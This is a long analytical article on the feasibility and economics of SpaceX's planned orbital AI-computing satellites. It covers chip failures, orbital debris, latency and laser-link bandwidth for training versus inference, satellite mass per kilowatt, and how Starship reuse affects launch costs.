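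SpaceX does have two narrower disadvantages. The first is delay, because chips lose value while SpaceX builds the satellite around them, tests it and launches it. At Turyshev's continuous depreciation rate of 20% a year, a chip that starts work a year late has already lost 18% of its value. The second is that SpaceX has to discard the power supply and cooling along with the chips. On the ground, an operator can put new GPUs into a building that lasts 20 years and use the same power connection.

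An old satellite has one advantage over an old server, which is that its outdated chips don't take power from new ones. On a ground site that is short of power, the owner has a reason to remove an outdated chip early because a new one could do several times as much computing with the same electricity. A satellite's power has no other use, so SpaceX can keep selling the output of old chips until something else on the satellite fails.

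The satellite might still fail while its chips could earn money. SpaceX has warned investors that its satellites would not last as long as their computers, which suggests that it expects similar chips on the ground to earn money for longer. Older chips do remain usable. Kim and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, though this is weak evidence of how much such chips can earn. If a chip on the ground earned money for seven years and lost 20% of its value each year, a chip in orbit that stopped after five would miss about 16% of that lifetime value. The loss would be smaller after subtracting the ground operator's electricity bill.

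### Testing, spare chips and new satellites

Musk's answer to the repair problem is to test chips rigorously before launch, NPR reports. Experience with large clusters gives him some support. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Its operators cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring problems, and they now exclude faulty machines before starting a large job. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's newer training job, 37 interruptions from corrupted data or numerical errors came from just seven of about 4,000 servers. Finding such servers before launch would prevent many interruptions.

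Testing will not catch every fault. Meta's engineers needed several hours to several days to find the cause of those errors, even with full access to the machines. A chip can also pass every test and then be damaged during launch, or fail from wear three years later. Longer tests would catch more faults but leave the chip less time to earn money before it is outdated.

SpaceX could also launch spare chips and switch them on as others fail. To have a full rack of 72 GPUs working after five years, a satellite would need about 44 spares if 9% of its chips failed each year, or about 13 if 3% did. This assumes that chips fail at the same rate when switched off. The 44 spares could add as much as $1.9 million to the $3.1 million of computing hardware in an AI1. Chips are the most expensive part of the system, so it would usually make more sense to run them all from the start and let the satellite's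 capacity shrink.

Software can keep the remaining chips busy when some fail. In Meta's older training job, only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automated systems handled the rest. Salpekar and colleagues tested a method that lets healthy groups of GPUs continue while a failed group restarts. With about 98,000 GPUs, it raised the productive share of training time from 44% to 80%. The daily visits to a data center therefore matter more for restoring lost capacity than for keeping the data center running.

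SpaceX would restore capacity by launching new satellites with newer chips, provided it had enough rockets. One AI1 would provide about 0.01% of a gigawatt, so losing one would barely reduce the fleet's capacity. If SpaceX replaced a fifth of the fleet each year, the average satellite would be two and a half years old. Turyshev accounts for the cost of waiting for a replacement by multiplying the penalty by 1 + λτ, where λ is the annual loss rate and τ is the time in years before the replacement starts work. At a loss rate of 10% a year, a six-month wait adds 5% to the penalty.

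A fault that disables many satellites at once would be harder to cover. In February 2022, a solar storm heated the upper atmosphere and made it denser, and the extra drag brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, according to Forethought. They were at only 210 km, far below their working height. A bad software update or a manufacturing defect could affect satellites at any height. Turyshev accounts for such events by multiplying their yearly probability by the share of capacity they would destroy. A 5% yearly chance of losing a fifth of the fleet would add one percentage point to the yearly loss rate. That average is useful for estimating costs, but customers would face the loss of the full fifth in the year it happened.

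### Collisions and debris

Debris has so far been a minor cause of lost satellites. Forethought found no confirmed Starlink failure from a debris strike in roughly 27,000 satellite-years (one satellite-year is one satellite in orbit for one year), so the true rate is probably below one failure per 9,000 satellite-years.

A larger satellite is more likely to be hit. AI1 measures 70 by 20 meters, about 14 times the area of the solar array on a second-generation Starlink. If the risk grows in proportion to area, up to about 0.15% of AI1 satellites would be lost each year, or 13 of the 8,333 that make up a gigawatt. That is far below the expected loss of chips, but at that rate a constellation of a million satellites could lose up to about 1,500 each year.

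Starlink's record of debris strikes is a weaker guide to the higher orbits in SpaceX's plan. Most Starlinks fly at around 550 km, where thin air slows debris until it falls and burns up, usually within years. SpaceX has applied for orbits up to 2,000 km, where debris can stay for centuries. About half of the planned satellites would use sun-synchronous orbits, which Forethought describes as one of the regions with the most debris. The record also includes only confirmed strikes that disabled a satellite, so it would leave out an unexplained failure or a small hole in a solar panel. A small hole in AI1's radiator could be much more serious than one in a solar panel.

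Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the size of the fleet. This is true of the risk from debris already in orbit, but close approaches between satellites become more frequent as orbits fill up. Starlink satellites already make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year, or 35 to 40 each. At the same rate per satellite, a million satellites would make about 100,000 a day, and crowding would probably push the rate higher.

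A satellite can avoid collisions only while it can steer. If 1% of a million satellites lost control each year, that would leave 10,000 more satellites drifting annually, about as many as the whole Starlink fleet today. Those at 600 km would fall fairly soon, but those in the highest orbits would remain in the way of every replacement SpaceX sent up. Each collision would create more debris, and Forethought warns that a chain of collisions could eventually make some orbits unusable.

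## Which AI work could run over satellite links?

Satellites could answer many requests to AI models, because a single AI1 satellite can hold a very large model and most users would barely notice the extra delay. Training a leading model across thousands of satellites would be much harder, and with today's laser links it could take hundreds of times longer than on the ground.

The Next Web's April survey listed both problems under latency, the delay before data arrives. Calling both latency conflates three different limits. A user has to wait for a signal to reach a satellite and return. Satellites that share a job have to exchange data quickly, which depends on bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) as well as delay. And the links between orbit and the ground have a limited total capacity.

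### How long would a user wait?

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a signal takes at least 3.7 milliseconds to reach a satellite 550 km overhead and return, and at least 13 for a satellite at 2,000 km, the top of SpaceX's range. Musk has said that orbital computing is "only a few milliseconds away", according to TechRadar's *Networking becomes the make-or-break factor*, but that is true only of the light-travel time. The Next Web put the round trip between ground and orbit at 60 to 190 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 50 for ground networks that deliver web content.

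Starlink's measured delays in well-served areas fall between those two claims. Starlink reports a median of 25.7 milliseconds at peak hours in the United States. Speed tests there by Ookla, reported by Techlicious, found about 50 milliseconds. In Japan, *StarRTT* (2026) found an average of about 35 milliseconds near Starlink's ground stations, and more than 40 milliseconds where the signal had probably passed between satellites by laser.

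Delays are much longer in places far from a ground station. *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (Bose, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two years of tests from 145 countries and found a baseline of 25 to 30 milliseconds in North America and Europe, more than 80 in countries such as Zambia, and more than 200 in the worst-served regions. Ookla's highest national figure was 282 milliseconds, in the Marshall Islands, according to RCR Wireless' *Starlink is winning the LEO-based internet race in major markets* (2026). The Next Web's range is therefore realistic for remote places, but delays elsewhere can be shorter than 60 milliseconds.

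AI1's orbit would add a delay that these tests do not include. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit stays above the line between day and night, so it is far from users at midday. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept this delay in Google's design in return for nearly constant sunlight. At noon on an equinox, the nearest part of the orbit is a quarter of the way around the Earth from a user at the equator. Lasers would have to relay the request across about 11,000 km, which adds at least 73 milliseconds to the round trip. At 40 degrees of latitude, the added delay would be about 41 milliseconds. With Starlink's usual 25 to 30 milliseconds included, users would wait roughly 100 milliseconds at the equator and 70 at 40 degrees, both within The Next Web's range. SpaceX could shorten the wait by sending midday requests to its satellites in tilted orbits.

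A round-trip delay of a tenth of a second matters little for a written answer that takes several seconds to generate, because the user waits for it only once. An AI agent that consulted computers on the ground 1,000 times during a task would lose less than two minutes. The delay would matter more for controlling a robot or holding a natural spoken conversation. A networking executive told TechRadar that AI systems also need data to arrive consistently, which is difficult when satellites move out of range and hand their connections to others.

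### Why training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. In the arrangement that van Berkel analyzes, every rack holds a complete copy of the model and calculates how its part of the batch should change the weights. Before the next batch, the racks average their results in an operation called an all-reduce, which keeps the copies identical. Chips inside a rack exchange data even more often because they split individual calculations among themselves.

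This exchange is slow even on the ground. Van Berkel cites a performance model from IMEC, a Belgian research institute, in which communication takes 20 to 50% of the training time for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Limited bandwidth accounts for almost all of that time, and the delay on each link has a negligible effect.

The Next Web was therefore looking at the less important limit when it argued that training requires delays of microseconds. Chips that share a calculation do need such short delays, but AI1 would carry a whole rack of them on one satellite. Traffic between satellites depends more on bandwidth. The Next Web also said that a link between satellites takes at least several milliseconds, which is true only over long distances:

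| Path | Distance | Light-travel time, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 2 m | 7 nanoseconds |
| Between satellites in a tight cluster | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds |
| Between neighbors in SpaceX's densest ring | 4 km | 13 microseconds |
| Between widely spaced satellites | 1,000 km | 3.3 milliseconds |

Distance also reduces bandwidth, because a laser beam spreads as it travels. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a beam from a 10 cm telescope would be at least 190 meters across after 5,000 km. A 10 cm receiver would collect 1.6 microwatts of the 5 watts transmitted. Commercial satellite links work with about that much light and carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Starlink's *Satellite Technology* page now lists up to 200 gigabits per second for each of a satellite's three lasers.

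Google's team estimates that a training cluster needs links of about 10,000 gigabits per second. Equipment from ground data centers can reach that rate but must receive about 240 microwatts of light. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, and satellites up to about 300 km apart could receive enough to use this equipment. A satellite could also send up to four beams side by side at 1.25 km, or up to 16 at 320 meters. In a laboratory test across a short gap, the team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, about a twelfth of the target rate.

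### Google's cluster and SpaceX's rings

Google's Project Suncatcher would keep its satellites close together to make such links possible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within 1 km of a central point, at an average altitude of 650 km. The satellites form a flat grid, and the distance between neighbors varies from about 100 to 200 meters. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, but every orbit takes the same time, so the group stays together with little thrust. The cluster's elliptical outline goes through two cycles of shape change each orbit.

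The Earth's equatorial bulge would gradually distort the grid. Google's team calculates that a small change to the orbits would limit this drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the grid's center, which a satellite's thrusters could correct.

A gigawatt of computing needs far more than 81 satellites. The number that fits grows with the square of the cluster's radius, so 8,000 satellites at the same spacing would need a radius of about 10 km. AI1 is 70 meters wide, so the gaps between neighbors would be as little as 30 meters. Nobody has flown a formation nearly that large and dense.

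SpaceX plans to spread its satellites through many orbits instead of flying them in one cluster. In the densest ring of its representative layout, neighbors would be close enough to exchange data over Google's faster links. But the 8,333 AI1 satellites needed for a gigawatt would stretch about 33,000 km along the ring, three quarters of the way around the Earth, so data for distant satellites would have to pass through thousands of others.

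### 8,000 satellites against 8,000 racks

Van Berkel compared the bisection bandwidth of a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with that of 8,000 satellites of about the same computing power. Bisection bandwidth is the amount of data per second that can pass between two halves of a network. A Clos network connects the data center's racks through layers of shared switches, so many pairs can exchange data at once without blocking each other.

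Satellites have no shared switches, so van Berkel connects them in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In a 2D torus, each satellite links to four neighbors, and the last satellite in every row or column links back to the first. In a 3D torus, the satellites form a cube and each links to six neighbors. Because the edges are joined, the two halves of a torus meet in two places, so the orbital formulas contain a factor of 2.

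| | Ground, Clos | Orbit, 2D torus | Orbit, 3D torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection bandwidth | ½ × N × W × B | 2 × N^(1/2) × B | 2 × N^(2/3) × B |
| Speed of one link (B) | 100 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Result for N = 8,000 | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

Here N is the number of racks or satellites, and W is the number of links from each rack (72). GB/s and TB/s are gigabytes and terabytes per second, and 12.5 GB/s equals 100 gigabits per second. The ground network has 2,880 times the bisection bandwidth of the 3D torus and about 12,800 times that of the 2D torus.

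To find out how much this slows training, van Berkel compares the amount of calculation in a step with the data that must cross the middle of the network:

calculations per byte = (k / c) × batch size

The system does about 6 calculations per weight for each token (k) and exchanges about 12 bytes per weight (c). With a batch of a million tokens, it does about 500,000 calculations for every byte exchanged.

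For a model with a trillion weights, one training step needs 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations and moves 12 terabytes. The ground data center, at about half its theoretical speed, would finish the calculations in 3 milliseconds and could move the data in 0.4 milliseconds. The satellites could calculate just as fast, but moving the data would take 1.2 seconds in the 3D torus and 5.3 seconds in the 2D torus, making training about 400 and 1,800 times slower, respectively. Common all-reduce methods would triple the 3D transfer time and double the 2D one, because they send data across the middle of a torus once for each dimension.

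Van Berkel calls this a "rather crude model" and treats his conclusion, that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much, as a rough indication. Both of his satellite formations are speculative. In one respect they are also more favorable to SpaceX than its own layout, because he places the satellites only a few hundred meters apart and gives each four or six links. If each satellite in SpaceX's densest ring were linked only to the ones ahead and behind, just two links would connect the ring's two halves. At Starlink's current 200 gigabits per second per link, moving the 12 terabytes would take four minutes. Links to other rings would help, but the satellites in those rings might be much farther away.

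### Could training in orbit catch up?

Faster links would close most of the gap. If every satellite in the 3D torus had Google's 10,000-gigabit links, moving the data for one step would take 12 milliseconds, about four times as long as the calculations take. The 0.6-millisecond delay for each crossing of the network would then start to matter too.

Batch size matters just as much. Van Berkel considers a million tokens typical for a trillion-weight model, but a batch ten times as large would give the chips ten times as much work between exchanges. The calculations would then take 30 milliseconds, and even three crossings of the 3D torus over Google's links would take only 36 milliseconds. On these assumptions, satellites could come close to the speed of a ground data center. However, too large a batch makes training less effective, and the satellites would still have to aim tens of thousands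 of laser beams while holding formation.

Van Berkel considers three other remedies:

- Satellites with eight times as much computing would reduce the fleet to 1,000. That would make the problem worse, because only a quarter as many links would cross the middle, unless each satellite also carried more lasers.
- Separate communication satellites could act as the switches of a Clos network, flying in a plane parallel to the computing satellites.
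- New training methods could exchange less data. Van Berkel sees no obvious replacement for the all-reduce, but Google's team points to promising research on training with less communication. If satellites averaged their results every 100 steps instead of every step, they would need about a hundredth of the bandwidth, though the model might learn less from the same amount of text.

Starcloud has proposed avoiding laser links by docking computing modules of about 40 megawatts to a shared structure. Forethought agrees that this would solve the bandwidth problem, but the design would require assembly in space on a scale nobody has attempted. Van Berkel concludes that training leading models competitively in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

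### Is most AI computing training?

SpaceX could find customers without training leading models in orbit. Notebookcheck reports that SpaceX designed the satellites to run inference, and SpaceX's website describes sending finished results to Earth. The Next Web conceded that satellites might suit inference, but said that training accounts for "the overwhelming majority" of demand for AI computing.

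Evidence from 2026 contradicts that. Futurum (2026), a market research firm, estimates that training's share of spending on AI platform infrastructure fell from 73.9% in 2022 to 41.4%, and that inference overtook training in 2025. It expects training's share to fall to 28.3% by 2030. These figures cover a market of about $39 billion, a small part of what companies spend on AI hardware. A broader estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte, cited in Metavert's *AI Inference vs Training*, puts inference at about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

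Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also found that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers. If so, their training runs cannot make up most of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for AI agent inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Some training could run on separate satellites too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, so satellites could do it independently and send the results to a data center on the ground, which would update the weights. A single satellite could also train a small model or adapt an existing one, since all the fast links it needed would be on board.

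### How large a model fits on one satellite?

AI1 would carry roughly the equivalent of one GB300 rack, which has 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 20.7 terabytes in all. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Even if half the memory went to the working data that a model keeps for each conversation, the rack could hold a model with about 10 trillion one-byte weights.

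Power is a tighter limit than memory. The rack draws 140 kilowatts, which is below AI1's peak of 150 but above its average of 120, so the satellite could run it at about 86% of full power on average. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Musk raised the figures in July to about 160 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, with help from batteries. SpaceX still lists the lower figures on its website.

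Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-weight model for interactive use, so one copy should fit on a satellite. In his analysis, the speed of a chip's memory limits inference more than the network does. He thinks keeping each job on a single satellite is a reasonable goal and will probably be achievable soon as chips become more efficient.

A model too large for one satellite could run on two, with the first half of its layers on one and the second half on the other. For each token, data would have to travel to the second satellite and back before the model could start the next token. If the satellites are 4 km apart, light makes that round trip in 27 microseconds, which is negligible. At 1,000 km it takes 6.7 milliseconds, so a model that normally produced 50 tokens per second for each user would slow to about 37.

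### How much data can reach the ground?

Sending data between orbit and the ground is a separate problem from sending it between satellites. Turyshev measures a job's need for this link by dividing the data it sends and receives by the energy its computers use:

communication intensity = data between orbit and ground / energy used for computing

He then calculates the highest intensity that a satellite can sustain:

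ceiling = (terminals × share of time in use × peak data rate) / average computing power

His example has one laser terminal with a peak rate of 200 gigabits per second, equal to the record a NASA mission set in 2023. The satellite has a line of sight to one of four ground stations 20% of the time, and each station has a 50% chance of clear sky. If their weather is independent, at least one is clear 94% of the time. Error correction and reconnecting take up 30% of the remaining capacity. The average rate is then 26 gigabits per second, about 13% of the peak. Adding stations to improve the odds of clear weather would help little, because those odds are already close to 100%.

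A satellite with one terminal and 100 kilowatts of computing, 80% of it in use, could exchange up to 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. With the same terminal, the limit falls to 14.8 gigabytes for a one-megawatt satellite and 1.48 for a ten-megawatt one. Smaller satellites have an advantage because each has its own terminal.

That advantage disappears if the satellites have to wait for ground stations. Turyshev's example assumes that a station is always free, which he calls a substantive assumption. If four stations with ten beams each served 10,000 satellites totaling one gigawatt, each satellite would have a beam 0.4% of the time, and its ceiling would fall from 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour to about 0.6.

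SpaceX would use the Starlink network instead, which reaches the ground by radio and so depends less on clear skies. Converge Digest put the network's total capacity at about 450,000 gigabits per second in July 2025, with more than 1,500 ground antennas in the United States. If orbital computing had all of that capacity, one gigawatt of computing could transfer about 200 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour it used, but 100 gigawatts could transfer only about 2. Starlink also serves millions of internet customers. If a tenth of the capacity were available for computing, the full 100-gigawatt constellation could transfer about 0.2 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

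Even 0.2 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour would be enough for written answers. A token of text is about four bytes. A satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing that produced a million tokens per second, a very high rate for one rack, would send 0.12 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. Long prompts would add to this, but satellites could store documents that users refer to repeatedly. Video would use up the capacity much faster.

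The links could also carry text for training. At 26 gigabits per second, a satellite could receive 15 trillion tokens in about five hours and pass them to others by laser, provided the uplink was as fast as the downlink. Uploading a video collection of 100 million gigabytes would take almost a year. Turyshev therefore treats uplink and downlink as separate limits, and considers long training runs suitable for orbit if the data is already there. His test covers only the ground link, so a training run can pass it and still be impractical because of the links between satellites.

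Turyshev uses the ground link to compare three classes of work:

- **Processing data from space.** A satellite that discards cloudy images or picks out useful parts of a picture sends less data to the ground than it would without the computer. He considers this the best early use.
- **Computing within a communications network.** Satellites that already relay data could also store popular files, plan routes or detect security threats. The computers would share the cost of the links with the main service.
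- **General computing for users on Earth.** Satellites compete directly with ground data centers and gain little from being in orbit. He considers only a narrow range of jobs suitable, such as simulations and offline video rendering, which need a lot of calculation, little communication and no quick reply.

SpaceX's plan belongs mainly to the last class, although sharing Starlink's links gives it some of the advantages of a communications network. Turyshev rates interactive services as poor candidates because they need large amounts of data and quick replies. This applies to a program that constantly searches a large database on the ground, but a chatbot's written answers need very little data and can tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second.

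## What would it cost to launch a kilowatt of computing?

Launching one gigawatt of computing could cost $2 billion or $60 billion, depending on whose figures one uses. The formula is simple:

launch cost per kilowatt = mass per kilowatt × launch price

Mass per kilowatt is the kilograms SpaceX must launch for each kilowatt of IT power, and launch price is the cost of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit. The lower total combines Musk's estimate of mass with a price that Starship might reach. The higher total combines a mass from the lower part of Turyshev's range with roughly today's price. The evidence on mass favors the critics, at least for existing hardware. The price depends mainly on how often SpaceX can fly each Starship, and the company has not yet reused an upper stage.

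### How much does a kilowatt weigh?

Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne is equivalent to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev arrives at 34 to 59 by adding up the parts:

| Part of the satellite | Kilograms per kilowatt | Mass at AI1's 120 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 | 2.0 tonnes |
| Batteries | 0 | 0 |
| Radiators | 12.5 | 1.5 tonnes |
| Everything else ("fixed mass") | 5 to 30 | 0.6 to 3.6 tonnes |
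| Total | 34 to 59 | 4.1 to 7.1 tonnes |

Turyshev assumes solar panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram, including their frame and wiring. A kilowatt of computing would need 10 kilograms of them, but the satellite must also power its other equipment and make up for electrical losses, wear and brief periods of shadow, which raises the total to 16.9 kilograms. He gives a range of 30 to 165 watts per kilogram for spacecraft arrays. Even at 165, the panels alone would weigh about 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is Musk's allowance for the whole satellite.

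For the radiators, he multiplies 2.5 square meters of radiating surface per kilowatt by 5 kilograms per square meter. The fixed mass is the least certain part. For a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing, a little smaller than AI1, he allows 200 to 700 kilograms for the structure and unfolding mechanisms, 80 to 500 for thrusters and propellant, 20 to 400 for radiation shielding, and 300 to 2,000 for the packaging and cooling around the chips. With steering, electronics, communications and a safety margin, the fixed mass comes to 7 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt, somewhat more than in his main budget. In his worked example, 20 such satellites and four others that relay their data to the ground have an average total mass of 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

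Turyshev also calculates a lower limit, which ignores wear, electrical losses and the heat that radiators absorb. Even then, the panels and radiators weigh 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt, more than twice Musk's total. But the limit applies only to the panels and radiators Turyshev assumes, and lighter designs could fall below it.

The budget includes no batteries because it is for a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit. For satellites in SpaceX's tilted orbits, batteries would add 4 to 23 kilograms per kilowatt, based on Turyshev's ranges, and larger solar arrays would add about 8 more. The total mass would then be between 47 and 91 kilograms per kilowatt.

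### Could AI1 be much lighter?

SpaceX does not appear to have published AI1's mass, but the satellite's reported power density implies 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes, or 14 to 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average computing power. That is more than Musk's original figure but less than half of what Turyshev's budget would give for the same satellite.

Part of the gap comes from Turyshev's heavy radiators. Counting both faces, he allows 10 kilograms per square meter of radiator panel, compared with 3.6 in Forethought's design. Forethought's figure would cut the radiators from 12.5 to 4.5 kilograms per kilowatt. Its lighter solar array, which nobody has flown, would cut the solar panels to about 10.5 kilograms per kilowatt, even with Turyshev's allowance for other equipment. Adding the lowest fixed mass for a 100-kilowatt satellite brings the total to 22. If SpaceX also accepted that power would fall as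 the solar panels aged, the total would be about 18, the top of AI1's range. AI1's reported density is therefore possible, but only if SpaceX does well on every part at once.

Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt looks out of reach for a first design. Forethought's lighter array and its lightest radiators, at AI1's published area, would take up about 9 of those kilograms, even with no allowance for panel wear. On a satellite with AI1's power, that would leave about 100 kilograms for the computers, structure, lasers and thrusters.

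SpaceX's newest internet satellite, the third-generation Starlink, is a useful check because it is already flying. Van Berkel gives its mass as 2,000 kilograms, and Forethought calculates that its solar array weighs 554 kilograms and produces about 50 kilowatts. The whole satellite therefore weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. AI1 could weigh less per kilowatt because it does not need Starlink's complex antennas. But a 120-kilowatt array built the same way would weigh 1.3 tonnes, leaving only 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes for the rest of AI1, so SpaceX needs lighter panels than the ones it now launches.

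Forethought's cost model implies masses close to Turyshev's. In its conservative scenario, radiators weigh 5.7 kilograms per kilowatt and make up 13% of the satellite's mass, so the whole satellite weighs about 44 kilograms per kilowatt. The median scenario implies about 35. Until SpaceX publishes the measured mass of a finished AI1, 40 kilograms per kilowatt is a reasonable estimate for current technology, and 14 to 18 is a design target.

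### What does a launch cost today?

Articles published in April put the current launch price between $1,000 per kilogram and the "low thousands" that Brock reported. Some of these figures are what customers pay, while others are closer to SpaceX's own costs.

SpaceX lists the Falcon 9, the rocket it uses for most launches, at $74 million for up to 22,000 kilograms, according to Turyshev. A customer who used all that capacity would pay $3,360 per kilogram, and one who used half would pay about $6,700. SpaceX presumably spends less than the list price to launch its own satellites, since it pays itself no profit, but a limited search found no reliable figure for its internal cost. At $1,000 per kilogram, a full Falcon 9 flight would cost $22 million, less than a third of the list price. The $1,000 figure is therefore more plausible as SpaceX's own cost, or as the price on a larger rocket, than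 as what a Falcon 9 customer pays. Forethought's estimate for today, roughly $1,500 per kilogram, would mean $33 million a flight.

The destination also affects the price. Companies usually quote a rocket's capacity for the easiest low orbits, but the rocket can carry less to the high, nearly polar orbits that SpaceX wants for half its satellites.

SpaceX's own launch cost is the right figure for its constellation as long as it has spare rockets. If Starships are scarce, each flight carrying AI satellites also costs SpaceX the revenue from selling that flight to someone else. Competitors such as Starcloud would have to pay SpaceX's price, which might stay high even if its costs fall. Forethought thinks rival rockets are three to five years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, less than a third of what Forethought expects from Starship, and Blue Origin has shelved work on a reusable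 upper stage.

### What does Starship have to do?

Starship is 124 meters tall and has two stages. The lower stage, a 33-engine booster called Super Heavy, lifts the upper stage, called Ship, and then flies back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it. Ship continues into orbit, releases its satellites and returns to the same arms. SpaceX recovers the boosters of its Falcon rockets but loses the upper stage on every flight, so full reuse would be new.

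Ship is much harder to recover than the booster because it returns from orbit, far higher and faster. Its underside heats to more than 1,400 °C during re-entry. Reusing Ship will save much money only if the heat shield can survive that repeatedly without expensive repairs. Forethought reports that Musk called this the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

Starship has progressed rapidly since critics wrote about it in April, when it had flown 11 times without reaching orbit and some flights had ended in explosions. On its 13th flight, on 24 July, it released working Starlink satellites for the first time, though on a suborbital path (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). It first reached orbit on 28 September and released more satellites there (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st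 time*).

The 15th flight, which began on 13 November, was the most important for launch costs. Ship circled the Earth 14 times, released 26 Starlinks and returned after 22.5 hours to the tower, where the arms caught it (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). SpaceX had never recovered a Ship from orbit before. It had also planned to catch the booster, but a fuel-system alarm made the booster divert to the sea.

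Reusing a rocket stage requires reflying it as well as catching it. SpaceX has caught boosters on three flights and reflown boosters twice, but has not shown that it can turn either stage around quickly (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). The company was still examining how well the recovered Ship's heat shield had held up. Musk said that this Ship could fly again (Ingrassia, 2026, *Qué hará Elon Musk con el cohete reutilizable Starship tras su regreso*), but SpaceX chose a different one for the next flight, planned for 16 December at the earliest (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). The 33-day gap would be the shortest yet between Starship flights, but the flight would not test whether a used Ship can fly again.

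### How much would reuse save?

Forethought estimates SpaceX's cost per kilogram by spreading the price of each stage over the flights it makes:

cost per kilogram = (booster cost ÷ booster flights + Ship cost ÷ Ship flights + operations) ÷ payload

It assumes $60 million to build a booster and $30 million to build a Ship. Operating costs include any refurbishment and fall as SpaceX gains experience.

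| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Building cost per flight | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 tonnes | $32 |
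| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

A Starship that SpaceX throws away can carry more because it needs no landing fuel. Even so, recovering both stages cuts the cost per kilogram by about 80% after ten flights each. Falcon boosters typically make about 15 repeat flights, and the record is 33, so 25 flights is a realistic goal for the Starship booster. Upper stages have no comparable history of reuse.

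SpaceX would get much of the saving from the first few repeat flights. If each booster flew ten times and each launch carried 150 tonnes, the cost would be $173 per kilogram with two flights per Ship and $113 with five. But so far SpaceX has shown only that a booster can fly twice. With two flights per booster and one per Ship, the cost would be about $360 per kilogram on Forethought's assumptions.

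Fuel and ground crews cost money on every flight, even if the rocket is reused. Forethought estimates that each flight would need $900,000 of propellant, for 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, and about $1.1 million of ground operations. With a 150-tonne payload, the minimum launch cost is therefore about $13 per kilogram. A later version of Starship, which SpaceX says will carry 200 tonnes, could lower that to $10.

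The estimates are sensitive to repair costs and payload. If heat-shield repairs added $10 million to each flight, the cost at ten flights would rise from $93 to $160 per kilogram. On the November flight, 26 Starlinks would have weighed 52 tonnes at van Berkel's figure of 2,000 kilograms each, about a third of the payload Forethought assumes. With loads that small and no added repairs, the $93 would instead rise to $269. SpaceX may have kept the load light because the flight was a test, but large folded satellites could also fill the payload bay before they reach the weight limit. The formula also leaves out the costs of development, new launch sites and rockets lost in accidents, which SpaceX has to pay too.

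### From $2 billion to $60 billion

Van Berkel multiplies Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt by a launch price of $200 per kilogram. A gigawatt of satellites would then weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and $1,500 per kilogram, a gigawatt would weigh 40,000 tonnes and cost $60 billion. The table shows how much of the difference comes from each factor.

| Mass per kilowatt | At $1,500/kg (today) | At $200/kg | At $93/kg (ten flights per stage) | At $51/kg (25 flights per stage) |
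|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | $15 billion | $2 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 14 kg (AI1, low estimate) | $21 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 40 kg (current technology) | $60 billion | $8 billion | $3.7 billion | $2.0 billion |

The higher total is 30 times the lower one because the mass is 4 times greater and the price 7.5 times greater. In the expensive case, launch alone, excluding satellites and chips, would cost at least as much as the $35 billion to $60 billion that van Berkel estimates for an entire data center on the ground. In the cheap case, launch would add 3 to 6% to a budget of that size.

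A critic can therefore be right about the satellites' weight and still be too pessimistic about launch costs. If SpaceX flew each stage 25 times, a gigawatt of satellites four times as heavy as Musk promised would cost $2 billion to launch, the same as in van Berkel's calculation. At today's price, the extra weight would add $45 billion. Even at the lower price, heavier satellites would need more launches.

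### What do the price thresholds mean?

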